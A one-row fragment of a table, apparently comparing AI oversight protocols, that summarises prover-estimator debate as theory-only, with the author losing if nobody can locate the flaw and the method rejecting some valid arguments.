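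| Theory only | Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Author loses if nobody can locate the flaw | Rejects some valid arguments |
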